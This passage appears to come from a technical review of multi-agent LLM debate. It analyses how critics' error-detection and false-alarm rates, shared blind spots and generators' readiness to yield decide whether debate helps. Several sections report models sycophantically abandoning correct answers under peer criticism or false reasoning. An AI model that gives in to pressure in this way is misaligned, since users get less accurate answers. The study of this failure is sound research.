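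Another term fits the distinction between repairs and breakages better. Team structures that amplified errors more did relatively worse at high baselines (p = 0.030 after allowing for the six benchmarks). This suggests that a high baseline hurts a team most when the team tends to introduce errors, though the term is not significant after correcting for the many terms tested.

The researchers also checked the threshold on the software and command-line tasks and report that it held in 94% of cases. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) points out that this check used the best of the four teams. If all four were as good as a single agent, the best of them would beat it about four times in five by luck. Gains below 45% are therefore weak evidence for the threshold, but the lack of gains above it is stronger evidence. The debating team alone beat a single agent in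 five of nine cases below 45%, and in one of nine at or above it. Each score came from only 20 tasks, so regression to the mean probably exaggerates the difference.

*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* also tested the threshold on customer service, using a model to play the customer. A single agent was the better choice at every level of ability. One likely reason is that customers reveal information a little at a time, so a team can't divide the work in advance. This suggests that a low single-agent score isn't enough for a team to help, although only two of the scores were clearly below 45%. With a different simulated customer, a tie near the threshold became a ten-point gain for the team.

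### When the baseline is too low

A single model that gets everything wrong leaves the most room for improvement, but debate may then have no correct answers to build on. Parmar and colleagues repeated their error-finding task on 15 tables with at least 10,000 rows, split into blocks of 500. Qwen3 and DeepSeek R1 had F1 scores near zero with or without debate. Claude still gained from debate on 11 of the 15 tables, but its average gain was 10.0 points, compared with 27.4 on tables of up to 100 rows.

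The debate benefit condition seems to predict the opposite, because a lower generator accuracy (p_g) makes it easier to meet if the critic's accuracy and the repair probability stay the same. In practice, all three tend to fall together. If the critic is a copy of the generator and the table is too large for either to follow, the critic will miss errors too. A critic that catches 2% of errors can't raise accuracy by more than 2 points, however much room there is.

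Claude's smaller gain has other possible causes. The researchers suggest that both models overlooked more errors in longer blocks, and that neither could compare rows in different blocks. The 15 tables also differed from those in the main experiment, which may explain some of the difference in gain.

*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi, 2026) reports a similar pattern on questions that require combining two, three or four facts. With Llama 3.1 8B, debate's lead over a vote was largest on the three-fact questions, at 13 points, and smaller on the easier two-fact and harder four-fact questions. The lead varied less with Ministral 3 8B, a stronger model.

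### Debating only the uncertain answers

If debate mostly introduces errors on easy questions and corrects them on hard ones, it should work better when models debate only the hard questions. Without an answer key, a system has to estimate which questions are hard, usually from the model's confidence or from disagreement between several answers.

*From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026) gives an example of how confidence can help decide which items to debate. The task was to identify how the parts of an argument relate to one another. Debating every item improved 249 predictions and worsened 236. Most changes to uncertain initial predictions were improvements, but 62% of changes to the most confident ones made them worse. Debating only the least certain 14% of items avoided most of this damage.

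Yoa and colleagues' method, in which a leading model consults others only when it is uncertain, gave good results at low cost. These are the results for Gemini 2.0 Flash on 500 maths problems:

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 80.0% | 700 |
| Vote over seven answers | 86.4% | 5,200 |
| Debate on every problem | 74.8% | 11,800 |
| Debate when uncertain | 87.2% | 1,100 |

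Running the selective method five times and voting on the results raised accuracy to 88.0%, for about as many tokens as the ordinary vote. The lead of eight problems could be due to chance. The main comparison also leaves out a selective vote, in which the model would answer again several times when uncertain instead of debating, so the gain could come from spending more effort on the right problems rather than from debate.

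Confidence also misses many errors. In the same study, the most confident answers were right 85.5% of the time and the least confident 50.9%. Confidence is informative, but about one in seven of the most confident answers was wrong, and a system that skips debate on these answers will leave those errors unexamined.

#### Safe is not the same as useful

Julia Hu and colleagues tested disagreement as a signal. For each of 300 questions, a model answered three times and the majority answer won. Separately, two copies of the model debated the question and a moderator gave the final answer. The paper's counts for Llama imply these rates of repair and breakage, compared with the vote:

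| The three answers | Questions | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 127 | 17 of 61 (28%) | 18 of 66 (27%) |
| Two agree | 99 | 14 of 56 (25%) | 17 of 43 (40%) |
| All differ | 74 | 16 of 62 (26%) | 2 of 12 (17%) |

Debate had a clear net benefit only when all three answers differed. The researchers conclude that disagreement shows where debate is safe but not where it is useful, because at least two answers agreed on 31 of the 47 questions that debate corrected. Their abstract describes all 31 as unanimous, but only 17 were. With Ministral, at least two answers agreed on a smaller share of the corrected questions, 13 of 27.

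The rates also suggest that debate was safe when all three votes differed because there were few right answers to break. Llama's vote was right in only 12 of those 74 cases, and debate repaired about a quarter of its wrong answers whether or not the votes agreed. For Ministral, debate broke 9 of the 18 right answers in this group, compared with about 11% when the votes were unanimous, but it also repaired 14 of the 75 wrong ones, so it still repaired more answers than it broke. Disagreement was useful mainly as a sign that the vote was often wrong, not because the debaters handled right answers more carefully.

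Debating only the three-way splits scored 45.0% with Llama and 50.7% with Ministral. These scores were 1.3 and 1.7 points higher than using either voting or debate, whichever scored better overall, on every question, but neither gain is statistically significant. Someone with the answer key who chose between the vote and the debate on each question could have gained 12.3 and 9.0 points. Those figures overstate what a better signal for when to debate could achieve, because even two votes by the same model would sometimes differ by chance, and picking the right one each time would seem to show a large gain.

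On GSM8K, where Llama's vote was already right 83.3% of the time, debate scored only 60.7%. Both the high baseline and the debate format may have contributed to the lower score. Each debater had 192 tokens for its opening answer, compared with 320 for each answer in the vote, and the shorter limit may have cut off some solutions.

The researchers also tried to find wrong answers that had won unanimous votes. They asked Llama for one reason its answer might be wrong, then asked if it would change the answer. It changed all 127 unanimous answers, including the 66 that were right. The wording of the prompt may have caused this, but since Llama changed right and wrong answers alike, its changes can't show which answers to debate.

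## How well critics detect errors

When Llama changed all 127 of its unanimous answers, it in effect acted as a critic whose error-detection rate (s) and false-alarm rate (f) were both 100%. A useful critic has to flag wrong answers more often than right ones, and in debate it usually has to do so by a large margin. The maximum margin depends on the *generator–verifier gap*, the difference between how well models check answers and how well they produce them.

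### Why checking can be easier than answering

Solving a Sudoku can take a long search, but checking a finished grid only means looking for repeated digits. A critic can often show that an answer is wrong without checking all of it. One input that makes a program fail is enough, and so is one row of a table that contradicts a proposed postcode. Showing that an answer is right tends to take longer, because every part of it has to be correct.

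Answers to factual questions are often no easier to check than to produce. A critic without a reference book can't confirm the name of a river unless it already knows the name, and then it could have answered the question itself. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and found that checking helped more with Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics problems than with questions about common sense, science and general knowledge.

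A check that suits one task can also fail badly on another. Parmar and colleagues gave one critic a checklist that included whether a proposed value already appeared in the table. When the task was to fill in missing values, this check rejected 66.3% of valid answers. The generator alone was right 78.5% of the time. If it had abandoned every answer the critic rejected, it would have lost about 52 right answers per 100 questions and corrected at most 21.5 wrong ones. Accuracy actually fell by 10.5 points, so many of the false alarms can't have turned a right answer into a wrong one.

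### How large the gap is

The simplest measure of the gap is p_c − p_g, the critic's verification accuracy minus the generator's baseline accuracy. A critic that approves everything has a gap of zero, because it is right whenever the generator is. Lu and colleagues use *verifier gain* instead, which is the share of approved answers that are right, minus p_g:

gain = p_g(1 − f) / (p_g(1 − f) + (1 − p_g)(1 − s)) − p_g

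The verifier gain is roughly the improvement to expect if the generator keeps trying until the critic approves an answer. It is positive whenever s is greater than f, which is much easier to satisfy than the debate benefit condition. Suppose a critic catches 70% of errors and objects to 30% of right answers, and the generator is right 90% of the time. Out of 100 answers, the critic approves 63 right ones and 3 wrong ones, so about 95% of the approved answers are right. In a debate with a fully compliant generator, the same critic would lower accuracy to 70% at best. Wrong objections do less harm in resampling because the generator just tries again, so a positive verifier gain doesn't imply that debate will help.

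Lu and colleagues had models check their own answers, answers from other models in the same family (such as Llama 3 models of different sizes), and answers from other families. Checking their own answers brought the smallest gains, and checking other families' answers brought the largest. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to approve their own wrong answers. The critic received only the problem and the proposed answer, so a model checking its own answer was much like a separate copy of that model checking it.

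One explanation is that strong models already check their work while solving a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek-R1's, but in only 1% to 2% of solutions from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. Counting phrases is a crude test, but if the explanation is right, the model has already overlooked most of the remaining errors once.

Parmar and colleagues argue that a separate critic does better than self-checking because it challenges claims that the generator wouldn't challenge in its own work. This remains a hypothesis because they didn't measure the critic's two error rates. They did report a large gain in finding faulty cells, apparently with the same model as both generator and critic. This suggests that a copy of the generator can be a good critic when it can look up the evidence.

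### Errors by strong generators are harder to detect

The most detailed measurements of s and f come from Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*. They had each of 15 models (GPT-4o and 14 open-weight models with 2 to 72 billion parameters) check answers from all 15. The questions included 2,347 maths problems, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions and 901 questions on reasoning about text.

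Each model answered every question 64 times. The researchers then selected eight of its answers to each question, four right and four wrong where possible. Each critic wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect". To compare generators fairly, the researchers measured s only on questions that every generator got wrong at least once, and f only on questions that every generator got right at least once.

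The generator's strength had only a mild effect on how often critics approved right answers. Most critics approved over 70% of them, and the share rose towards 100% for the strongest generators. The generator's strength had a much larger effect on how often critics caught wrong answers. On the maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the errors made by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those made by Qwen3-32B. Nearly all critics showed the same trend on all three kinds of question.

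Weak generators often contradict themselves or make arithmetic slips, which a critic can spot without solving the problem. A strong generator is more likely to miss a case early and then reason consistently from the mistake. Zhou and colleagues had another model look for surface errors in wrong answers and found fewer in those from stronger generators.

Mistakes in the answer key could exaggerate the trend. Suppose the scoring program marks 1% of right answers as wrong. When the generator is right half the time, about 1% of the answers marked wrong are actually right. When it is right 95% of the time, 16% of them are, and a critic that correctly approves those answers appears to have missed errors. But this would lower a measured detection rate of 68% only to about 58%, so it can't explain a fall to 17%.

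The error-detection rate is therefore a property of a particular critic, generator and task, and it can fall as the baseline rises. To see what this does to debate, suppose that every caught error gets repaired, the generator accepts every objection, and the false-alarm rate is 5%:

| Generator's accuracy | Errors caught | Repaired per 100 | Broken per 100 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
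| 60% | 68% | 27.2 | 3.0 | +24.2 |
| 90% | 68% | 6.8 | 4.5 | +2.3 |
| 90% | 17% | 1.7 | 4.5 | −2.8 |

For the stronger generator, the fall in the detection rate turns a small gain into a loss. The critic in the last row would need a false-alarm rate below 1.9% to avoid doing harm.

#### Hard problems and false alarms

Critics raised false alarms more often on difficult questions, while their detection rate showed no clear trend. They often solved the problem themselves and compared the results, so a critic that got the wrong answer would reject a right one. On hard problems, 39.1% of the false alarms that Zhou and colleagues examined involved a mistake in the critic's own solution.

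Cheng and colleagues found a similar pattern on hard competition problems. Their single GPT-5.2 judge caught about 82% of wrong answers but rejected 48% of right ones. At those rates, debate would lower the accuracy of any generator that always changed its answer when the judge rejected it, if more than 63% of its first answers were right. This would be true even if the generator corrected every wrong answer the judge caught.

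Models that were better at solving problems were generally better critics, but this relationship was weaker at the extremes. On hard maths problems, the average of s and 1 − f levelled off at about 65%, where guessing gives 50%. A stronger critic therefore doesn't necessarily help on the problems that the generator is most likely to get wrong.

### Shared blind spots

A critic's overall accuracy can hide a tendency to make the same mistakes as the generator. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied this by having two models judge the same claims. If the models accept shares e₁ and e₂ of the false claims, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

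e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁) × e₂(1 − e₂))

Dividing this by e₁ gives the share of the first model's errors that the second one misses. Their results show an average ρ of 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. If the generator accepts 20% of false claims, these correlations imply the following detection rates:

| Critic | False claims it accepts | Generator's errors it catches |
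|---|---|---|
| Same family, equally accurate | 20% | 51% |
| Different family, equally accurate | 20% | 59% |
| Same family, more accurate | 10% | 68% |
| Different family, more accurate | 10% | 74% |

If the errors were independent, the equally accurate critic would catch 80% of them. Using a critic from a different model family helps, but in this example halving the critic's error rate helps about twice as much. Accuracy on the task therefore seems a better guide for choosing a critic than which company made the model.

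Pairing models from different families had an even smaller measured benefit. Across 15 open-weight models and five datasets, both models in a pair accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With another way of reading the models' judgments, the rates were 8.4% for same-family pairs and 8.9% for different-family pairs. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether the two models shared a family.

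These figures come from *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, whereas a critic in a debate gives its verdict in text. The models also judged fixed claims, and Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's answers.

This seems to conflict with the larger gains that Lu and colleagues found across model families. The mix of generators may explain part of the difference. When a strong Qwen3 model checked other families, the generators included the weaker Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, whose errors are easier to detect and which have more room to improve. Lu and colleagues also found that critics approved more wrong answers when the generator's solutions resembled their own. But strong models probably produce similar solutions, so that comparison may not separate the effect of similarity from the effect of strength.

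#### Are the errors shared because the questions are hard?

Using models from different developers gives less protection against shared errors as models improve. Elliot Kim, Nikhil Garg and colleagues studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and found that larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time.

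Much of the overlap in models' errors may be due to question difficulty. In the self-published working paper *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, Zinner (2026) compared models on 27,842 test items. The median chance-adjusted agreement between models was 0.498, but after adjusting for each item's difficulty, the remaining correlation was −0.018. In a separate test with ten models, a small positive correlation remained across model families.

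However, the adjustment estimates difficulty from how often models fail. A misconception that every model shares therefore makes a question look hard, and the adjustment removes the errors that no critic would catch. The cause of a shared error makes little immediate difference to a debate, because the critic misses the error either way, but it matters more when choosing a remedy. If the question is hard, an equally capable critic from another company will probably fail too, and a stronger model or better evidence is a more promising fix.

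### Disagreement as a sign of error

If two models make different mistakes, one model can reveal an error in the other's answer, without any debate, by assigning that answer a low probability. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) measured a second model's perplexity on the first model's answer, which is higher when the wording is less probable under the second model. They compared this with the first model's uncertainty about its own answer.

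The score they used, *AUROC*, is the chance that a wrong answer looks more suspicious than a right one, so 0.5 is guessing. On MMLU's exam questions, the second model's perplexity averaged 0.73 and the first model's own uncertainty 0.59. These are some of their results for models of similar size from different families:

| Task | Model that answered (accuracy) | Second model (accuracy) | Own uncertainty | Second model's perplexity |
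|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | OLMo 7B (56%) | Qwen2.5 7B (72%) | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Trivia with a source text | Llama 3 8B (43%) | Qwen2.5 7B (65%) | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Trivia from memory | Qwen2.5 7B (59%) | Llama 3 8B (67%) | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| GSM8K | Mistral 7B (54%) | Llama 3 8B (61%) | 0.66 | 0.70 |

Using a second model to detect errors worked best when the first model was confidently wrong. On MMLU, OLMo's own uncertainty predicted its errors no better than chance, while Qwen's perplexity predicted them well. On trivia questions, the models' own uncertainty was informative, and a second model's perplexity predicted errors less well.

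Gorbett and Jana conclude that on knowledge questions, a different model of the same size is enough, even if it isn't stronger. Across their MMLU pairs, the difference in accuracy between the models had no clear relation to how well the method worked. But in all four pairs above, the second model was more accurate despite being a similar size. The tests also used small models, with at most 8 billion parameters, and their errors may be easier to detect than those of current leading models.

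High perplexity in a second model flags an answer without giving a reason, so it can't replace a critic that raises an objection for the generator to assess. It may be more useful for deciding which answers to debate, and it takes little compute because the second model only has to read the answer. It will still miss errors that both models share. In Gorbett and colleagues' study of fixed claims, disagreement exposed only about 40% of the more accurate probe's mistakes.

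### Eight models reviewing conference papers

Peer review tests critics on long documents with no answer key. Wei, Mueller and colleagues had up to eight models from different families review 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences (*Second Opinions or Echoes?*, December 2026). They compared the models' reviews with the conferences' records of the human reviews, discussions and decisions.

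A single model's scores agreed with human reviewers' scores about as well as other humans' scores did. But eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, because the models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of humans. Even when pooled, the models' reviews omitted 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised.

*When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that discussion moved the models' scores closer together but not closer to the human scores. Nine AI decision-makers unanimously disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of submissions after reading AI reviews, compared with 5.8% after reading human reviews. Wei and colleagues also tried six remedies, including more varied models and instructions not to conform, but none both made the judgments independent again and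 improved the panel's scores.

The study measures agreement with people, who are sometimes wrong. Some weaknesses that the models didn't mention may not have been real, and the main measure of omissions doesn't count real problems that only a model found. The study is better evidence that the models make similar criticisms than that they are poor reviewers.

Deliberately inserted errors give a clearer standard. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested AI reviewers on papers with such errors and used a panel of models to judge which ones each review caught. For one astrophysics paper, one of the study's researchers repeated the panel's work by hand. The panel counted 34.8% of the errors as detected, and the researcher counted 31.1%. Both counts imply that the reviewers missed about two-thirds of the errors, but this was only one of 15 papers.

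### Measuring a critic before using it

Because s and f depend on the generator and the task, published figures can't show whether a particular critic is good enough. A developer can estimate both rates in five steps:

1. Run the generator on questions like those it will face in use, and have experts or an answer key mark its answers. This also gives p_g.
2. Select a sample of wrong answers and a sample of right ones, large enough to estimate each rate separately.
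3. Give these answers to the critic without the marks, using the same instructions and tools as in the planned debate.
4. Use the wrong answers to calculate s and the right ones to calculate f.
5. Calculate a confidence interval for each rate. Gorbett and colleagues use the *Clopper–Pearson* interval, which is exact and works for small samples.

If a critic flags 70 of 100 wrong answers, the 95% interval for s runs from about 60% to 79%, so 100 is barely enough to tell 0.70 from 0.60. The number needed depends on the comparison. These figures give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level:

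| Comparison | Wrong answers needed |
|---|---|
| One critic at 0.70 against a fixed threshold of 0.60 | About 180 |
| Two critics, 0.70 and 0.60, tested on the same answers | About 230 |
| Two critics, 0.70 and 0.60, tested on different answers | About 360 for each |

The middle figure applies when 20% of the errors are caught only by the better critic and 10% only by the other. The test needs fewer answers when the critics overlap more in which errors they catch.

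The hard part of testing a critic is finding enough wrong answers. A generator with 60% accuracy produces 180 errors in about 450 answers, but one with 95% accuracy needs about 3,600. Several wrong answers to the same question also provide less information than the same number from different questions. If there are four per question and the critic's verdicts on them have a correlation of 0.3, it takes about 340 errors to provide as much information as 180 independent ones.

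Right answers are easier to collect than wrong ones, but a strong generator requires a precise estimate of f, the critic's false-alarm rate. A critic that flags none of 100 right answers could still have a false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%. If the generator is right 95% of the time, a rate of 3.6% would make about 3.4 right answers wrong in every 100, when only five were wrong to begin with.

Inserting errors into good answers makes it easier to get a large sample, but the test will overstate how well the critic detects the generator's own errors if the inserted ones are more obvious. The developer should also repeat the test after upgrading the generator, because a critic's detection rate can depend heavily on which model made the errors. Qwen2.5-72B detected 68% of one model's errors but only 17% of another's.

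Some errors that a generator and critic share can be found without knowing the correct answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If the generator and critic both accept both claims, they must share an error. This test gives only a minimum for the number of shared errors, because it misses cases where both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

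The developer can then put the measured rates into the formula for break-even accuracy. Suppose a critic flags 140 of 200 wrong answers and 20 of 200 right ones, and the generator repairs half of the caught errors. The best estimates are then s = 70% and f = 10%, which give a break-even accuracy of 78%. The 95% intervals are about 63% to 76% for s and 6% to 15% for f. The low end of s and the high end of f give a break-even accuracy of 68%, while the opposite ends give 86%. If the generator complies with every objection, debate will probably help it when its baseline accuracy is below 68% and harm it when its baseline is above 86%. Between those values, the developer needs a larger sample or a trial of the full debate.

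## How generators respond to wrong criticism

Those thresholds assume that the generator accepts every objection. If it can tell which objections are wrong, even a critic that raises many false alarms does little damage. The harm that debate does on some tasks might therefore come from how the two models interact, in which case a developer could remove it without changing the task. Parmar and colleagues call the harm on generation tasks "structural" because it persisted when they reworded the critic's instructions, but they also report that they removed it by letting the critic run code and telling the generator to demand evidence.

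### What happened in the transcripts

To find out why debate made cleaning steps worse, the researchers analyzed transcripts for 50 tables. Their default critic had instructions to look for errors and dispute everything. It raised an average of 23.5 points per table, and the generator agreed with 95.3% of them. Of the steps added during debate, 51.9% had no basis in the data. The researchers call it *critique-induced confusion* when the critic reports a problem that doesn't exist and the generator tries to fix it.

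The final sequences averaged 13.3 steps, compared with 10.3 for a lone generator, so agreeing with about 22 objections added only about three steps. Many objections must have changed existing steps or changed nothing, so the 95.3% probably overstates how much control the critic had over the answer.

The paper mostly describes the generator as replacing correct steps with invented ones, but its figures suggest that adding unnecessary steps was a bigger problem than dropping correct ones. With debate, only 35.3% of the columns the generator targeted needed cleaning, down from 46.1% without it. The generator still targeted about 79% of the columns that needed cleaning, the same as without debate, so it rarely dropped a column that mattered.

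### Six sets of instructions for the critic

The researchers then compared six critics. The *adversarial* critic was the default, and the *de-adversarial* one had the hostile language removed. The *verification* critic checked facts, the *constructive* one acted as a collaborator, the *checklist* critic worked through fixed checks, and the *minimal* one had hardly any instructions. These are the changes from a lone generator, in percentage points:

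| Critic | Cleaning steps | Missing values | Finding errors (F1) | Error questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | −6.7 | −2.0 | +18.5 | −2.0 |
| De-adversarial | −7.4 | −3.0 | +21.9 | +1.0 |
| Verification | −2.9 | −1.5 | +12.3 | +1.0 |
| Constructive | −2.8 | −1.5 | +27.2 | +4.0 |
| Checklist | +1.2 | −10.5 | +12.6 | 0.0 |
| Minimal | +1.1 | −6.5 | +22.6 | −16.0 |

Every critic helped with finding errors, and those gains are statistically significant. None of the other changes is marked as significant, and half of the results for cleaning steps and for finding errors come from only 20 tables. These results are therefore good evidence that debate still helps with finding errors when the prompt changes. They are weaker evidence that it still harms the other tasks, since two critics slightly improved the cleaning steps and a loss of 1.5 points on missing values is three questions out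 of 200.

Hostile language doesn't seem to cause the harm, because removing it made no difference to cleaning steps. The number of objections may matter more. The verification and checklist critics raised about three points per table, compared with 23.5 for the adversarial critic, and both did better.

The checklist was the best critic for cleaning steps and the worst for missing values. It checks that a value exists in the table, which makes sense for a cleaning step because the step can't work if it refers to something that isn't there. But the right value for an empty cell may not appear anywhere else in the table, so the check rejected two-thirds of valid answers. The other third presumably passed because the same value appeared in another row.

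Many of the rejected answers survived the debate. The 95.3% agreement rate on cleaning steps therefore can't be used to estimate how often an objection ruins an answer about missing values.

Hiding the models' roles also changed what the critic wrote. It hedged and called the work mostly sound when the prompts identified the generator, but rejected bad steps outright when they used only "Agent A" and "Agent B". With roles hidden, the share of steps that referred to existing columns rose from 80.3% to 82.5%, while the share of cells that matched the clean table fell from 91.5% to 89.8%. Neither change is significant.

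### Running code and demanding evidence

None of these critics could test an objection before making it. In a further experiment, the critic could write short Python programs and run them on the table. For example, it could count the duplicates in a column before claiming that there were any. Separately, the researchers instructed the generator to accept only objections that cited specific evidence in the data.

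The scores below are the share of Claude's cleaning steps that refer to existing columns. The self-checking result comes from 78 tables and the others from 84.

| Who checks the steps | Can run code | Must cite evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one | No | No | 81.4% |
| The generator itself | Yes | No | 80.1% |
| A separate critic | No | No | 74.3% |
| A separate critic | Yes | No | 81.7% |
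| A separate critic | Yes | Yes | 86.7% |

Code alone brought debate back to the level of a lone generator. Adding the evidence rule raised the score by another five points, putting debate 5.3 points above the lone generator (p < 0.05). A model that checked its own steps with the same tools did not improve.

The evidence rule cut the generator's agreement with the adversarial critic from 95.3% to 60.3%, and the average number of steps from 13.3 to 9.4. But without code, the rule had little benefit detectable in the experiment. The best pairing without code, which used the verification critic, scored 80.7% on 50 tables, compared with 78.0% for a lone generator.

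A lower agreement rate helps only if the generator rejects more bad objections than good ones. The researchers conclude that it did, but they don't report separate acceptance rates for good and bad objections.

They also suggest that debate does more harm when the generator is more compliant, but their comparison of models doesn't support this. Qwen3 agreed with only about 60% of objections, yet the text-only critic lowered its score by 11.4 points, compared with 7.0 for Claude. Qwen3's loss isn't statistically significant, but it provides no evidence that rejecting more objections protected the model.

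The measure may exaggerate how well the remedy works, because an ordinary program could find steps that refer to nonexistent columns by comparing each step with the table's header. A critic that runs code has an obvious advantage on such a test. The researchers don't report whether the combined version also produced cleaner tables, which is what a user would care about.

### Does the critic have to be separate?

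Parmar and colleagues conclude that "adversarial separation is essential", meaning that the critic must be separate from the generator. They present this as the result of a two-by-two experiment, with or without a separate critic and with or without code. But their version with both a separate critic and code also has the evidence rule, which the self-checking model lacks.

The fairer comparison is between the two versions that had code but no evidence rule, in which the separate critic scored 81.7% and the self-checking model 80.1%. That 1.6-point gap, on about 80 tables, could easily be due to chance. A self-checking model that had to find evidence before changing a step might have done as well as the combined version, but the researchers didn't test one. They also tested the combined version only with Claude.

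The explanation that code made the separate critic a more accurate checker than the generator is untested, because neither checker's error rate was measured. The results show that the harm depends on the procedure, since changing it turned a clear loss into a gain on the same task, but not that a second model caused the improvement.

### How readily models yield to each other

Other experiments have found behavior similar to Claude's, though its high agreement rate could be specific to that model and prompt. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* tested groups of three models drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. When debaters changed their answers, they went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. A group of one Llama and two Mistral models scored 40.0% on MMLU by voting on their first answers and 28.0% after debating, but on grade-school maths its score rose from 61.0%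 to 64.8%. Models were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other model in the group shared it.

*The Cost of Consensus* found even more extreme cases among groups of ten small models, which abandoned up to 70.0% of their right answers. Conformity was already high when each model could read only two of the others' answers. But models can also resist correction too much. In the logic puzzles in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, models in the minority kept right answers more readily than they corrected wrong ones.

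#### Changes that happen without criticism

Some of the answers that models change during debate would have changed without it. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five copies of GPT-4o answer MMLU-Pro questions and studied the 1,040 questions on which the copies disagreed. When asked to answer again, the copies changed 37.0% of their answers after reconsidering alone, 46.9% after reading the others' answers, and 50.6% after also reading the others' reasoning. A study that attributes every change to peers will therefore overstate their influence.

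Most of the gain in accuracy also came from reconsidering. On the disputed questions, the copies averaged 36.9% accuracy at first, 42.2% after reconsidering alone and 45.9% after reading the others' reasoning. A majority vote over all 4,900 questions scored 77.35% with or without the others' reasoning, but including that reasoning used 57% more tokens.

In a separate test, Hao and colleagues varied the support that a peer gave for a wrong answer. They recorded how often each model adopted it:

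| What the peer provided | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| The answer and a claim that it was correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| Generic text that didn't solve the problem | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| False reasoning about the question | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

These rates are higher than in ordinary debates because the researchers chose questions on which GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead. This probably explains some of the gap between GPT-4o and the other two models. Still, false reasoning about the specific question persuaded all three models most. That is a problem for any rule requiring a generator to demand evidence, because a critic can invent it. Code offers some protection because the generator can see a program's actual output, but the critic may still have run the wrong test.

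#### The listener matters more than the speaker

If models differ so much in how easily they yield, the choice of generator may matter more than the choice of critic. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with seven open-weight models and over 238,000 short texts. The models labeled the texts for sentiment or sarcasm, or answered yes-or-no common-sense questions. Each model gave a label, read a peer's opposite label and explanation, and chose again. The study repeated each step ten times and measured how much more likely the model became to choose the peer's label, from 0 (no effect) to 1 (complete reversal).

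Shifts often exceeded 0.5. Models varied more in how far they shifted as listeners (standard deviation 0.19) than in how far they shifted others as speakers (0.10). The data cover only four large models on three tasks, but they suggest that testing how a generator responds to objections is at least as important as making the critic more persuasive.

A developer can't judge how well a generator will resist bad criticism from how consistently it answers on its own. Gemma 27B gave the same label in all ten runs for about 98% of the sarcasm texts, yet its average shift as a listener was 0.89. GPT-OSS 20B was much less consistent alone but shifted by only 0.28. In roughly 7% to 15% of exchanges, depending on the task, criticism made the listener more likely to repeat its original label.

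Reminding a model of its own answer made Qwen 72B harder to sway but had no effect on Llama 70B. Llama shifted Qwen by 0.13 when Qwen could see its earlier label and explanation, and by 0.76 when it couldn't. With the roles reversed, Llama shifted by 0.53 either way. Explanations also affected which answer the models favored. When Laustsen and colleagues swapped the labels and explanations of Llama 70B and GPT-OSS 20B, both models still tended to favor what GPT-OSS had written. This could be due to the quality of GPT-OSS's explanations or their length, since they averaged 23 words and Llama's only 7.

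The study measures influence, and a large shift is good if the peer is right. When the researchers checked accuracy separately, it had improved mainly on sarcasm, the hardest task, and mostly fallen on sentiment, the easiest. This is the expected pattern if models accept corrections and mistakes about equally easily, because they have more right answers to lose on easy tasks.

### Telling models to resist

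The simplest remedy is to ask the model to stick to its answer. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* tested a prompt that told debaters they would receive a payoff for each correct answer and should maximize it. The prompt did not significantly reduce changes from right to wrong answers, and in many cases these changes became more frequent.

Hao and colleagues found that encouraging independence can improve accuracy if the right models are encouraged. They first used the answer key to select copies that had started with the right answer, then gave a prompt encouraging independence to those most likely to switch to a wrong one. Accuracy in this group rose by 14.6 points. Without the answer key, they could predict which copies would change their answers but not whether the change would be good. The same kind of prompt then made copies resist good criticism as well as bad. It reduced harmful changes by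 1.4 points and helpful ones by 2.1, and accuracy did not improve.

Other procedures are meant to make criticism easier to assess. In *PEAR* (2026), a reviewer must identify the first incorrect step in a solution or report that there is none, and the debaters are told to accept only claims that fix a real error. *Beyond Answer Sharing* (2026) proposes that a debater inspect one response, locate the mistake and explain how it affects the conclusion. A specific objection gives the generator something to check, but the generator may not be able to check it. The judges who summarized the critic instead of testing its claims had also received specific objections.

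Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with others whether or not they are right, may partly explain the problem. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) found that more sycophantic judges resolved fewer disagreements correctly (r = 0.64). This correlation may not be causal, since less able judges might both copy more and decide worse.

### Training models to criticize and to listen

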